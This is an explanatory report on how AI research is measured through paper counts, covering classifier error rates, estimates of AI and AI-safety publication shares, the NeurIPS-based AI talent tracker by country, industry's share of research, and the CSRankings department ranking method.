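arXiv's coverage limits what the classifier can learn. AI papers began to appear there only around 2010, and nearly all are in English. Authors at Chinese institutions contributed to 9% of arXiv papers but 39% of CSET's full collection, while the figures for the United States were 25% and 13%. The classifier has therefore seen relatively little Chinese research, and it cannot read papers that have no English title or abstract. For Chinese-language papers, Schoeberl and colleagues recommended a keyword search, although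 they had not tested its accuracy.

### How a small error rate inflates a rare topic

The classifier's precision and recall are both nearly 90%, but its precision depends on how common AI papers are in the collection. The arXiv test set had 37,136 AI papers and 197,217 others. With a recall of 87%, the classifier found about 32,300 of the AI papers. Its precision of 89% means that it also accepted about 4,000 of the others, or 2% of them.

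Suppose the classifier has the same recall and still wrongly accepts 2% of other papers, but AI becomes rarer. This is what it would find among 100,000 papers:

| Real AI papers | Correctly selected | Wrongly selected | Total counted | Count relative to truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 13,920 | 1,680 | 15,600 | 0.98 |
| 3,000 | 2,610 | 1,940 | 4,550 | 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 870 | 1,980 | 2,850 | 2.85 |

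The two kinds of error nearly cancel out when 16% of the papers are about AI, as in the test set. But when only 1% are, the count is almost three times too high and most of the selected papers are mistakes. The count also understates growth. If the real number triples from 1,000 to 3,000, the count rises by only 60%, because the number of wrongly selected papers barely changes.

An analyst who knows the error rates can correct the share:

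true share = (counted share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the middle row, this gives (0.0455 − 0.02) / (0.87 − 0.02) = 0.03, which is right. But the false positive rate, the share of other papers that the classifier wrongly accepts, is hard to know. The classifier selected 2.7 million of roughly 62 million English-language papers in CSET's collection. The true number was about 1.7 million if it wrongly accepted 2% of the others, or about 2.8 million if it wrongly accepted 0.5%. The lower rate is plausible because the full collection includes fields such as medieval history, whose papers are easier to tell from AI than arXiv's other papers, which are mostly in computing, mathematics and physics. CSET could not measure the rate in the full collection because it had no labels for it.

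### Four totals for recent AI research

The 2026 AI Index counts about 258,000 AI publications in 2024, up from 102,000 in 2013. The count covers only English-language computer science, where AI made up 40.9% of publications.

CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research trends, uses newer versions of the arXiv classifier and has a wider scope. According to ETO's *Documentation*, it has separate models for AI, language processing, computer vision and robotics, and counts a paper as AI if any of them classifies it as relevant. ETO attributes 459,932 AI papers from 2019 to 2024, or 25% of the total, to authors in China, which implies about 1.84 million papers worldwide. The AI Index's total for those six years must be below 1.55 million, which is six times its 2024 count, because its counts for the earlier years were lower.

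Much of the difference probably comes from AI research outside computer science. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 papers on AI in medicine over those six years, about 10% of its AI total. ETO also combines OpenAlex with four other sources, whereas the AI Index uses only OpenAlex for these counts. ETO merges duplicate records and dates each paper to its earliest version, so a preprint from December 2023 that became a 2024 conference paper counts towards 2023.

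The other two totals are for 2024 alone. Digital Science's *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (2025) gives 60,000 AI publications, less than a quarter of the AI Index figure. A smaller database is unlikely to explain the gap, because Digital Science used Dimensions, which had nearly all the OpenAlex journal articles that Porter checked. The AI Index counts 124,000 AI journal articles alone, about twice Digital Science's total for all AI publications, so Digital Science must have used a much narrower definition of AI.

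At the other extreme, Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports a white paper's count of 273,900 AI publications from China in 2024, more than the AI Index counts worldwide. The white paper puts China's share at 29%, which implies a world total of about 944,000. The white paper is about AI for science, so its count probably includes many papers that apply AI in other fields.

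A single dataset can produce different totals depending on how papers are counted. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) takes its yearly figures from CSET's data by country, which use whole counting, meaning each country with an author on a paper gets credit for the full paper. Our World in Data adds the countries together to get a world total, so a paper by authors in France and Japan counts twice, and the total omits papers whose authors have no known country.

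### ETO's definition of AI safety

AI safety is harder to define than AI, because arXiv has no category for it and researchers disagree about what it includes. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes it as research on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real use, with as few harmful side effects as possible.

The definition of AI safety covers alignment with human values, the monitoring and control of AI systems, explainability, unwanted bias, and robustness to unusual or malicious inputs. A paper on recognising objects in blurry photographs could qualify. The definition usually leaves out arguments about what fairness means, most work on privacy, research agendas, and statistical studies of safety research itself. Public policy papers are also less likely to count, even when they discuss AI safety. ETO says the definition is deliberately broad, and warns that readers mainly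 concerned about the long-term risks of AI may have different research in mind.

To apply it, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and labelled each one. CSET researchers also labelled 256 of them independently, and the two labels agreed for 75% of these papers. The team then wrote 83 rules for roughly guessing whether a paper concerned safety, mostly from words in the title or abstract. They combined the guesses to label thousands more papers and trained a simple statistical model on those labels. The model had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on papers that staff had labelled by hand.

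If informed readers disagree about a quarter of the papers, some of the model's errors are probably disputes over what counts as safety. False positives are a bigger concern for the total. ETO took some of the papers for labelling from safety-related conferences and workshops, so safety was probably more common among them than in AI research as a whole. If the model wrongly accepted 1% of the 1.84 million AI papers, it would add about 18,000 papers to the safety count.

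Some of the rules used the year of publication, which may also affect measured growth. If those rules made recent papers more likely to receive a safety label, the model may have learned to do the same, and part of the measured growth would come from the method.

### The safety share of AI papers

ETO has published three sets of figures, in *The state of global AI safety research*, *Still a drop in the bucket* and the country table in *AI safety*. In the country table, 11,829 US papers make up 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000 papers, or about 3% of the 1.84 million AI papers.

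| Period | AI safety papers | Share of AI papers | Growth from first year to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% | 315% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 2% | 312% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% | not given for the world |

The increase from 2% to 3% may not all be real. In the second set, roughly 13,500 papers (30% of about 45,000) had American authors. The third set has only 11,829 such papers, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024, which should have more papers. ETO changed its data sources and its method of identifying institutions in October 2025, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

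Growth within the latest set is better evidence. Nine countries are among the top ten for both AI and AI safety, and in all nine, safety papers grew faster than AI papers as a whole. In the United States, safety papers increased by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 35% for all AI papers. In China, the figures were 365% and 119%. These numbers may change, since ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years can be substantially incomplete.

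### Narrower definitions and different venues

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, defines safety more narrowly than ETO does. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. There were four classes: safety, truthfulness and explainability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class covered work on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and on AI that pursues the wrong goals, so much of what ETO counts as safety belongs in the other classes.

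Stanford HAI's AI Index separately counts papers by keyword at these three conferences and at AAAI, AIES and FAccT. It divides what it calls responsible AI into four overlapping topics, including security and safety.

| Year | LessWrong: safety papers | LessWrong: share of accepted papers | AI Index: security and safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 162 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 215 |
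| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 276 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 521 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 641 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% | not available |

Between 2019 and 2025, the AI Index count grew fourfold and the LessWrong count 83-fold. The main reason for the difference is probably that the LessWrong category is built around frontier AI, and few papers from before large language models became common fit it. Someone who studied attacks on image classifiers in 2019 and attacks on chatbots in 2025 may have moved into the LessWrong category without changing fields. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the largest topic in the LessWrong data, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. The AI Index has a separate category for transparency and explainability, which probably includes many of these interpretability papers.

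The AI Index also finds that responsible AI as a whole has stayed at around 8% of papers at the general conferences since 2019. So one count shows a rapidly growing share at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, while the other shows a flat one. Both could be right if safety research on advanced models has grown while other responsible AI research has shrunk as a share of papers.

For 2019 to 2024, the LessWrong data give a safety share of 1.9%, compared with about 3% in ETO's data. The two sources differ in both their definition of safety research and the venues they cover, so the comparison cannot show how much each difference matters. The LessWrong post gives no error rate for its classifier. It also notes that much safety research appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts. It reports just nine conference papers on AI control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy system can do) and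 two on the welfare of AI systems.

### Why a share of papers is not a share of effort

ETO describes AI safety as a small fraction of "overall research effort" in the United States and China. Its data support this only for papers. To convert a share of papers into a share of researchers, an analyst also needs to know how often people publish:

share of researchers = share of papers × (papers per AI researcher / papers per safety researcher)

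If safety accounts for 3% of papers and safety researchers publish half as often as AI researchers in general, they make up 6% of researchers. If they publish twice as often, they make up 1.5%. Someone who works on both safety and other AI topics would have to be counted partly in each group, according to how they divide their time.

Counts of people can also use a different definition of the field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists safety organisations and estimates that the equivalent of 620 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025. ETO counts an average of more than 9,000 papers a year, which would be about 15 a year for each of those people if they had written them all. Most of the authors ETO counts must therefore work elsewhere, for example in university departments that study bias or explainability. The LessWrong data support this, since only 150 of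 the 954 safety papers checked for 2026 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder tracked in that dataset.

Converting safety's share of papers into a share of money or computing power takes further steps. If the average safety paper costs half as much as the average AI paper, 3% of papers represents 1.5% of the money spent on published AI research. The gap could be larger for computing power, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computation than training a new one. Companies also do research that they never publish, so even an accurate cost per paper would not give safety's share of all AI research spending.

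## Locating AI researchers by country and employer

The affiliation on a paper normally shows where an author worked at the time, but not where they studied or whether they have since moved. Analysts who study the migration of AI researchers therefore have to look up each person elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo did this for authors at the NeurIPS conference in its Global AI Talent Tracker, and several later studies have built on its work.

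### How the Talent Tracker worked

MacroPolo was part of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. For its first Tracker, Matt Sheehan and Ishan Banerjee sampled 675 authors with papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019. They recorded where each person took an undergraduate degree, went to graduate school and worked (Paulson Institute, 2020). They used the country of the undergraduate degree as a proxy for country of origin, so someone who grew up in China but went to college in Boston counts as American.

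Looking people up this way avoids most of the name matching that causes errors in OpenAlex. The analyst starts with one paper, which gives an author's subject, co-authors and institution, and only needs to find that person's homepage or CV, not decide which other papers by a Wei Wang are by the same person. The analyst can still pick a namesake's CV, or fail to notice that one person wrote two of the sampled papers.

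Accounts of how MacroPolo drew the sample differ. *Mapping AI’s Talent Pipeline* describes a random selection of authors, while *Global AI Talent Flows* (2021) describes a random selection of papers, whose authors made up the sample. Selecting papers would skew the sample towards prolific authors, because someone with three accepted papers would be about three times as likely to be included as someone with one.

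MacroPolo called these authors the top 20% of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepted 21.6% of submissions that year. But the acceptance rate is a share of papers, not of researchers. Someone who submits five papers is more likely to get at least one accepted than someone who submits one, and many AI researchers submit nothing to NeurIPS. The sample is better described as people who published at one selective conference.

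### Results from 2019 to 2025

In 2019, the United States had a large lead as a place for AI researchers to work, and much of that lead depended on immigration. MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020) reports that 88% of the Chinese researchers who completed graduate studies in the United States stayed there to work. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the analysis for NeurIPS 2022 and found that the share of researchers working outside their country of origin had fallen by 13 percentage points, to 42%.

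MacroPolo closed in 2025. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series in September 2026 with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, which covers NeurIPS 2025. (A page under MacroPolo's name, *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, also calls itself version 3.0, but it conflicts with the Carnegie results and is best ignored.)

| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
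| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Undergraduate degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Of those with a Chinese degree, share working in China | 34% | 57% | 69% |

Sources disagree on the 2022 figures. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) puts the American share that year at 42% and the Chinese share at 28%. By those figures, the American share fell by 8 points between 2022 and 2025 instead of 12, but China still overtook the United States.

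The number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States nearly tripled between 2019 and 2025, even though their share fell from 59% to 34%. The 2019 conference had about 5,000 authors, of whom roughly 3,000 worked in the United States. The 2025 conference had 25,677, of whom about 8,700 did. Over the same period, the number working in China rose from about 550 to 10,500.

Sheehan and Zhuang tested whether the change in the table came from Chinese researchers in America going home. They looked up the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had a Chinese undergraduate degree and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Most of the change in the Tracker must therefore come from newer authors, many of whom never left China. Comparing a fresh sample of authors every three years could not have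 shown how many of the earlier researchers had stayed.

The Carnegie Endowment also reports a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers for the United States in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures probably include moves from any point in a person's career, not just 2025, because they are close to the number of people in the sample who now work in each country minus the number who studied there. They also seem to cover only the sample, which is about 40% of the conference's authors.

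### Sampling error

The usual margin of error for a share in a random sample, at 95% confidence, is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share and n is the number of people. For the 59% of the 675 authors in 2019 who worked in the United States, it is 3.7 percentage points. For the 11% in China it is 2.4 points, so sampling error cannot explain the American lead.

This formula assumes that each person's country is independent of the next person's. If MacroPolo drew whole papers, that assumption is wrong, because co-authors often work in the same country. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of authors per paper and ρ measures how alike co-authors are in country, from 0 (no more than unrelated researchers) to 1 (always the same). With four authors per paper and a ρ of 0.5, the 675 people give only as much precision as 270 independent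 ones, and the margin of error for the American share grows to 5.9 points.

Small groups have much larger margins of error. MacroPolo warns in *Regional Dives* that its sample included fewer than 35 people from the Middle East. A share of 50% among 35 people has a margin of 17 percentage points, even without the correction for co-authors. MacroPolo also reports there that Singapore had lost 65% of its top-tier talent since 2019, which could reflect a handful of people moving. By 2025, two Singaporean universities were in Carnegie's top 20.

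The error grows when analysts divide a sample further. For example, MacroPolo (2019) estimated that there were 2,788 China-educated researchers, give or take 10%, of whom 2,054 worked outside China, give or take 19%.

Missing information is another source of error. The 100 people whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were 56% of the China-educated researchers in the 2019 sample, who were 29% of the whole sample. Dividing 100 by these two percentages gives a total of about 616 people, but the sample had 675. MacroPolo most likely could not find an undergraduate degree for about 60 authors and left them out of the percentages. These omissions bias the result if people who studied in some countries are less likely to put a CV online.

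### Three counts of NeurIPS 2025

The Economist also applied MacroPolo's method to 600 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS 2025. A third analysis, *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), used every accepted paper but counted institutions instead of people.

| Study | Coverage | Unit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 of 25,677 authors | Authors | 57% studied in China |
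| The Economist | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 papers | Authors | 51% studied in China |
| Praas and colleagues | All accepted papers | Affiliations on each paper | Tsinghua University first, Google second |

The first two studies measured the same thing and differ by six points. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), gives both figures as evidence of China's lead without discussing the gap. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Even if the co-authors in The Economist's sample were as similar as in the example above, its margin of error would be about three points, and Carnegie's should be smaller.

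The difference could come from how authors whose country is unknown are counted. The Economist's chart lists "NA" among its countries, presumably for these authors. If they made up a tenth of the sample, leaving them out would raise China's share from 51% to 57%.

Carnegie used AI tools to process its much larger sample of 10,000 authors. The margin of error would be under one percentage point if the authors were selected at random and the tools identified them correctly. But if the tools worked better for people with detailed homepages, or confused people who share a name, the results would have the same errors as other automatic matching.

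News reports sometimes misstate what a study counted. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* says that half the presenting researchers at NeurIPS 2025 "began their careers in China". The Economist's analysis had traced where they studied, and many of them went abroad before their first job.

The ranking of institutions also depends on the unit counted. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua came first, Google second and Peking University third in the affiliation data from Praas and colleagues, but Peking University is first in the Carnegie ranking. KrASIA also reports fewer accepted papers than Carnegie (5,290 against 5,823), probably because Carnegie included tracks outside the main conference.

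### One paper, three countries and a company

Suppose a paper has five authors. The first two work at a university in China. The third has posts at a British university and in the London office of an American company. The fourth works at a university in the United States, and the fifth works for the same company in California. Four common methods divide the credit like this:

| Method | China | Britain | United States | Company |
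|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fractional, by institution | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fractional counting by author gives each of the five authors 0.20 of the paper. It divides the third author's share equally between the university and the company, so the company gets 0.10 from that author and 0.20 from the fifth.

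*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) instead divides each paper equally among its distinct institutions. The example has four institutions, so each gets 0.25, and the two Chinese authors share their university's portion. The company's 0.25 all goes to the United States in the table because the company is headquartered there. This method favours institutions that contribute one author to a large team.

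First-author counting credits a paper only to its first author's country and employer, so a paper with a first author at a university in China and a co-author at a company counts for China and not for the company. This method suits questions about who led the work. The Economist used it to report that more NeurIPS 2025 papers had lead authors in China than in either America or Europe. Counting by corresponding author gives a similar measure. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that 40% of the articles the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025 had corresponding authors in China. In fields where the senior author is listed last or handles the correspondence, the two methods can assign the same paper to different countries.

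Hung (2025) applied fractional counting to OpenAlex data and found that the combined US and EU share of AI publications fell from over 57% in 2000 to under 25% in 2025. These publications cover a far wider range of work than NeurIPS papers, so the percentages aren't comparable with the Tracker's.

Analysts also have to decide whether to locate a multinational company's researchers by its headquarters or by the office where they work. If they use headquarters, the London office in the example counts as American, and Britain's author-based share falls from 0.20 to 0.10. MacroPolo's 2020 report used headquarters in its chart of researchers at American institutions and physical location in its chart of where Chinese researchers live. The choice matters most for Europe, where MacroPolo found that most top-tier researchers outside universities worked for American companies, such as Google DeepMind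 in London.

Praas and colleagues say that many leading researchers now combine university and company work, and they count both posts when a paper lists them. Kaiming He, a co-author of one of the most cited papers in AI, is a professor at MIT and also works at Google DeepMind. A database that records only one employer per researcher would have to omit one of his.

### Industry's share of AI research

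The best-known study of companies' role in AI is *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Only one of these four measures is a share of papers:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Type of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-conference papers with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) | Papers |
| New AI PhDs taking jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | About 70% (2020) | Graduate employment |
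| Largest AI models built by industry | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) | Records of AI models |
| Best benchmark results involving industry | 62% (2017) | 91% (2020) | Test results |

Companies' share of papers rose much less than their share of the largest models. Training a very large model takes computing power that few universities can afford, while a theoretical paper may need almost none. The number of papers with an industry author is therefore a poor measure of who controls the computing power.

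Even the 38% depends on how one counts papers with both academic and industry affiliations. *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) sorted NeurIPS 2020 papers by affiliation and found 1,163 with only academic affiliations, 122 with only industry ones and 613 with both. Industry took part in 39% of these papers, which is close to Ahmed and colleagues' figure. But only 6% came from industry alone, and splitting each mixed paper evenly gives industry 23%. A mixed paper also doesn't always involve collaboration, since a single author can hold both kinds of post.

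For the blog post *ML Publication Trends*, a language model labelled 12,887 different affiliations as either academia or industry. Some employers, such as government laboratories and non-profits like AI2, fit neither category.

Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index reported that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. However, Carnegie's top institution at NeurIPS changed from Google in 2022 to Peking University by 2025. Growth at Chinese universities is the obvious explanation, but companies may also have become less willing to publish.

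### Research that companies do not publish

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Such omissions also make it harder to update one of Ahmed and colleagues' measures, because outsiders cannot rank models by size when companies keep the sizes secret.

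Google later changed its publication policy. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, had told staff they would share papers only after the work had gone into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had added more layers of review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The company still publishes a great deal, so these reports are evidence of selective publication.

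An embargo on papers can look like a decline in research. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers a year at an even rate, then starts holding every new paper for six months. It publishes 50 in the first year and 100 a year after that, even though its research hasn't slowed. If it instead permanently withholds its 20 most valuable papers each year, its paper count falls by a fifth, but outsiders lose the papers they would most like to see.

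A company may also publish fewer papers because it has cut research or moved researchers to products. Other data can help distinguish these explanations. A company that is cutting research should employ fewer researchers and use less computing power for experiments. If it has become more secretive, staff and computing should hold steady while papers disappear mainly from commercially valuable topics, and some may appear late. A move to products should show up in job changes, product releases and perhaps patents. None of these signs is conclusive, because people who build products often also do research, and companies rarely disclose how much of their computing goes to each.

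Public data on staff have gaps too. According to the OECD's note on *LinkedIn data*, members report their own skills, and the data include only countries where LinkedIn covers at least 40% of the labour force, apart from India. The contributor lists in companies' technical reports are more direct evidence. The Hoover Institution (2026) used seven papers by the Chinese company DeepSeek to identify 356 researchers, over half of whom had never had an affiliation outside China. The Economist examined the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15% had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to 凤凰网. Such lists can show who works at a company even when it publishes little about the work, but they include only the people the company chooses to credit.

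Secrecy can also distort comparisons between countries. If two countries each have 400 researchers who publish at a conference, and companies in one of them stop 100 from publishing, that country's share of authors falls from 50% to 43% without anyone moving. This could explain some of the fall in the American share at NeurIPS, though nobody has measured how much.

Following people instead of papers avoids part of this problem. Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 researchers still at American institutions. Of these, 41 worked for companies, and many of those 41 had moved from universities since 2019. The study includes them whether or not they still publish, while a new sample from NeurIPS 2025 would include only those who had a paper there that year.

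## Ranking departments by papers: CSRankings

Universities and prospective students also use paper counts to compare departments. CSRankings is a website that ranks computer science departments by the papers their professors have published at selective conferences. Emery Berger, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, developed and maintains the site. Its code and data are public, so anyone can check the calculation.

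### From a list of professors to a score

CSRankings starts from a list of people and ignores the affiliations printed on papers. According to its *FAQ*, the list covers full-time, tenure-track faculty who can solely supervise PhD students in computer science. Full-time means at least 75% of an appointment, and CSRankings leaves out professors who now spend more than a quarter of their time in industry. Faculty in other departments, such as electrical engineering, qualify if they can supervise these students.

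Anyone can submit a name on CSRankings' *Faculty Submission* page, along with an ORCID iD and the professor's exact name in DBLP, including any four-digit number. Without the number, a professor called Wei Wang could be credited with all the papers on DBLP's holding page. The list gives each person one current affiliation, so when professors change jobs, their old papers count towards the new department's score, and when they retire, their papers no longer count.

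In July 2026, Berger's *Computer Science Rankings* divided computing into 27 areas, with one to three conferences counted by default in each. Five of the areas come under AI:

- artificial intelligence (AAAI and IJCAI)
- computer vision (CVPR, ECCV and ICCV)
- machine learning (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS)
- natural language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL)
- the web and information retrieval (SIGIR and WWW)

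Robotics is a separate area outside the AI group. Papers under six pages do not count.

CSRankings uses fractional counting, and the division includes authors who are not on the list. If a professor writes a paper with three students, the department gets 0.25 credits and nobody gets the other 0.75. Adding up a department's credits in one area gives its adjusted count there. The score combines the areas:

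average count = [(a₁ + 1) × (a₂ + 1) × … × (a_N + 1)]^(1/N)

Here a₁ is the adjusted count in the first area, and N is the number of areas the user has selected. The formula is a geometric mean, the Nth root of N numbers multiplied together. Adding 1 to each count prevents an empty area from reducing the score to zero.

### Two invented departments

Suppose Northfield works only on machine learning and earns 9 credits a year. Southfield earns 1 credit a year in each of machine learning, security and algorithms. After seven years, Northfield has 63 credits and Southfield has 21.

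With all three areas selected, Northfield scores the cube root of 64 × 1 × 1, which is 4. Southfield scores the cube root of 8 × 8 × 8, which is 8.

| Areas and years selected | Northfield | Southfield |
|---|---|---|
| All three areas, seven years | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Machine learning and security, seven years | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Machine learning only, seven years | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| All three areas, one year | 2.2 | 2.0 |

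Southfield ranks higher across three areas with a third of the credits, ties across two, and falls far behind in machine learning alone. In the last row, Northfield leads over one year but trails over seven, even though both departments publish at a constant rate. This happens because the added 1 makes up a larger part of each number when the counts are small.

The formula favors departments that publish in many areas. A single credit in algorithms would raise Northfield's seven-year score from 4 to 5, while the same increase from machine learning would take another 64 credits. With all 27 areas selected, even doubling a large machine learning count raises the score by less than 3%. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to AI research, and selecting only the AI areas gives a better one.

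The ranks of real departments also change with the dates chosen. Luo (2025), in *ICLR Points*, recorded that the University of California, Berkeley ranked 4th in CSRankings for 1970–2024 but 14th for 2019–2023, while Tsinghua University went from 13th to 3rd. A long period favours departments with many senior professors, whose early papers still count.

### Counting papers instead of asking for opinions

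Berger offers the site as an alternative to the *US News & World Report* rankings, which are based on surveys of department heads and directors of graduate studies. *GOTO Rankings Considered Helpful* (Berger, Blackburn and colleagues, 2019) argues that a department's reputation can take years to catch up with improvements, and that nobody knows enough about every department to judge them all. Mid-ranked departments are especially hard to judge because they may be strong in some areas and weak in others. Berger and colleagues want rankings with good, open data and a transparent, objective method, and they urge departments to stop answering the surveys.

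One of their examples is a *US News* list that ranked King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia fifth in the world for computer science. They use it to show what happens when rankers count journals but not conferences. This is more an argument against badly chosen publication data, which could affect any paper count, than against surveys. They also call the result implausible because nobody familiar with the field would agree with it, which is an appeal to reputation.

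The computer scientist John Regehr makes a more practical case in *The Real Problem with the US News Rankings*, which describes a student interested in operating systems and formal verification who selects those areas on CSRankings, finds the departments with active researchers, and follows the links to their work. This is useful even to someone who doesn't care about the overall order, and a survey score offers nothing similar to explore.

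Mark Guzdial, who studies computing education, accepts that anyone can reproduce the ranking, but in *Why I Don’t Recommend CSRankings.org* he calls it subjective because the people who write the code decide which work has value. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree with the choice of conferences and weights, but reply that users can at least see the basis for the result. Their reply doesn't address Guzdial's objection, which is about what the ranking counts rather than whether its method is public.

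### Which conferences count

*An ablation study on the use of publication venue quality* varied several decisions that go into ranking departments and found that the choice of venues affected the rankings most.

In *Some shortcomings of CSRankings*, data mining researcher Philippe Fournier-Viger objects that KDD, a leading conference in the field, does not count by default. KDD accepts about 10–20% of submissions, while the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS accept over 40% and do count. According to the FAQ, CSRankings leaves some conferences out because those within an area must be roughly equal in submissions, selectivity and impact, so that nobody has a reason to aim for the easiest. An older version, CSRankings' *Frequently asked questions*, gave the example of PLDI and POPL in programming languages, which had acceptance rates of 20% and 21%. This rule applies within an area, so it does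 not cover Fournier-Viger's comparison between data mining and robotics.

The geometric mean is a better answer. If ICRA is easy for everyone to publish in, robotics counts rise by a similar proportion in every department that works on robotics, and their order hardly changes. The FAQ describes the formula as adjusting for each area's size and publication rate. However, the adjustment is incomplete, because the robotics factor of a department with no robotics papers stays at 1 while the others rise. In an area where strong departments have 63 credits, their factor is 64 times that of a department with none, compared with 8 times where they have seven.

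Users can add KDD to their own view, but anyone who quotes the default ranking leaves it out. In a later post, Fournier-Viger reports that a maintainer had hinted at a change, but that nothing had happened more than a year later. KDD was still missing from the conference list that Luo took from the site in March 2025.

Guzdial objects mainly to the choice of areas. An area qualifies only if at least 50 R1 institutions (American universities with high research activity) have published at its top conferences in the past ten years. According to the FAQ, this threshold ensures enough activity for a meaningful ranking. That is reasonable for the United States, but a field that is large in Europe or China and small in America would be missing from a ranking of departments worldwide. Guzdial adds that the rule holds back new areas and that work published with other disciplines is not counted.

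Journals cause a similar problem. A reader of *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, called CSRankings useless for computational biology, where nearly all papers appear in journals. Another reader replied that DBLP does not index general science journals such as *Nature*, which explains the gap but does not make the ranking more accurate for that field. The same gap affects AI researchers who publish their applied work in medical journals.

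### Department size and missing researchers

CSRankings adds up papers across a department, so larger departments have an advantage. In a single area, 100 professors with two credits each have twice the total of 20 professors with five each. When one of Green's readers raised this, another answered that the site shows the number of faculty beside the score, and that an average per professor could penalise departments for hiring young researchers. A total is useful to a student who wants a wide choice of supervisors, but an average better measures how much a typical professor publishes.

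Large departments also tend to score higher in reputation surveys. *Faculty citation measures are highly correlated with peer assessment* (2017) found a correlation of 0.676 between department size and *US News* scores for 119 American programmes. This may be because large departments are better, or only because they are better known. In *Scholar Ranking 2023*, Shi, Chanda and colleagues (2023) combined measures of how well cited a department's typical professor is with counts of its well-cited professors. But they chose the weights to match *US News* scores as closely as possible, so their ranking partly reflects the survey's judgements.

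The list of professors can also be incomplete. One of Green's readers said in 2017 that it left out almost half of their laboratory's faculty, and was told to submit the missing names. Submitting names is now easier. CSRankings' *Computer Science Rankings* page on GitHub describes a form that accepts a whole department at once, with updates every quarter. The list still depends on someone in each department noticing who is missing.

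Company researchers cannot be added to CSRankings. This is a large omission for AI, where many papers have industry authors. CSRankings can help compare universities in AI, but it cannot show whether any of them publishes more than Google. Berger and colleagues point to another ranking, CSmetrics, that includes industrial laboratories.

### Co-authors and incentives

Green worries that dividing credit discourages collaboration. If a second student joins a paper by a professor and one student, the professor's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the students' shares add nothing to the department's score. The FAQ defends the division as a way to stop people from inflating a department's score by adding authors.

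Dividing credit only among listed professors would remove the penalty for working with students, but the FAQ gives several reasons against it. A professor's credit would change whenever a co-author joined or left the list. Professors would gain by working with companies instead of other academics, and would lose credit if their students became professors. These are good reasons to keep the present rule, but the penalty Green describes remains. Even with the penalty, the department gains if the second student helps the professor produce more than 1.5 times as many papers.

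Green also notes that theory papers in security usually have fewer authors than systems papers. Dividing credit equally among authors therefore favours theorists over systems researchers in the same area, and averaging across areas does not correct this.

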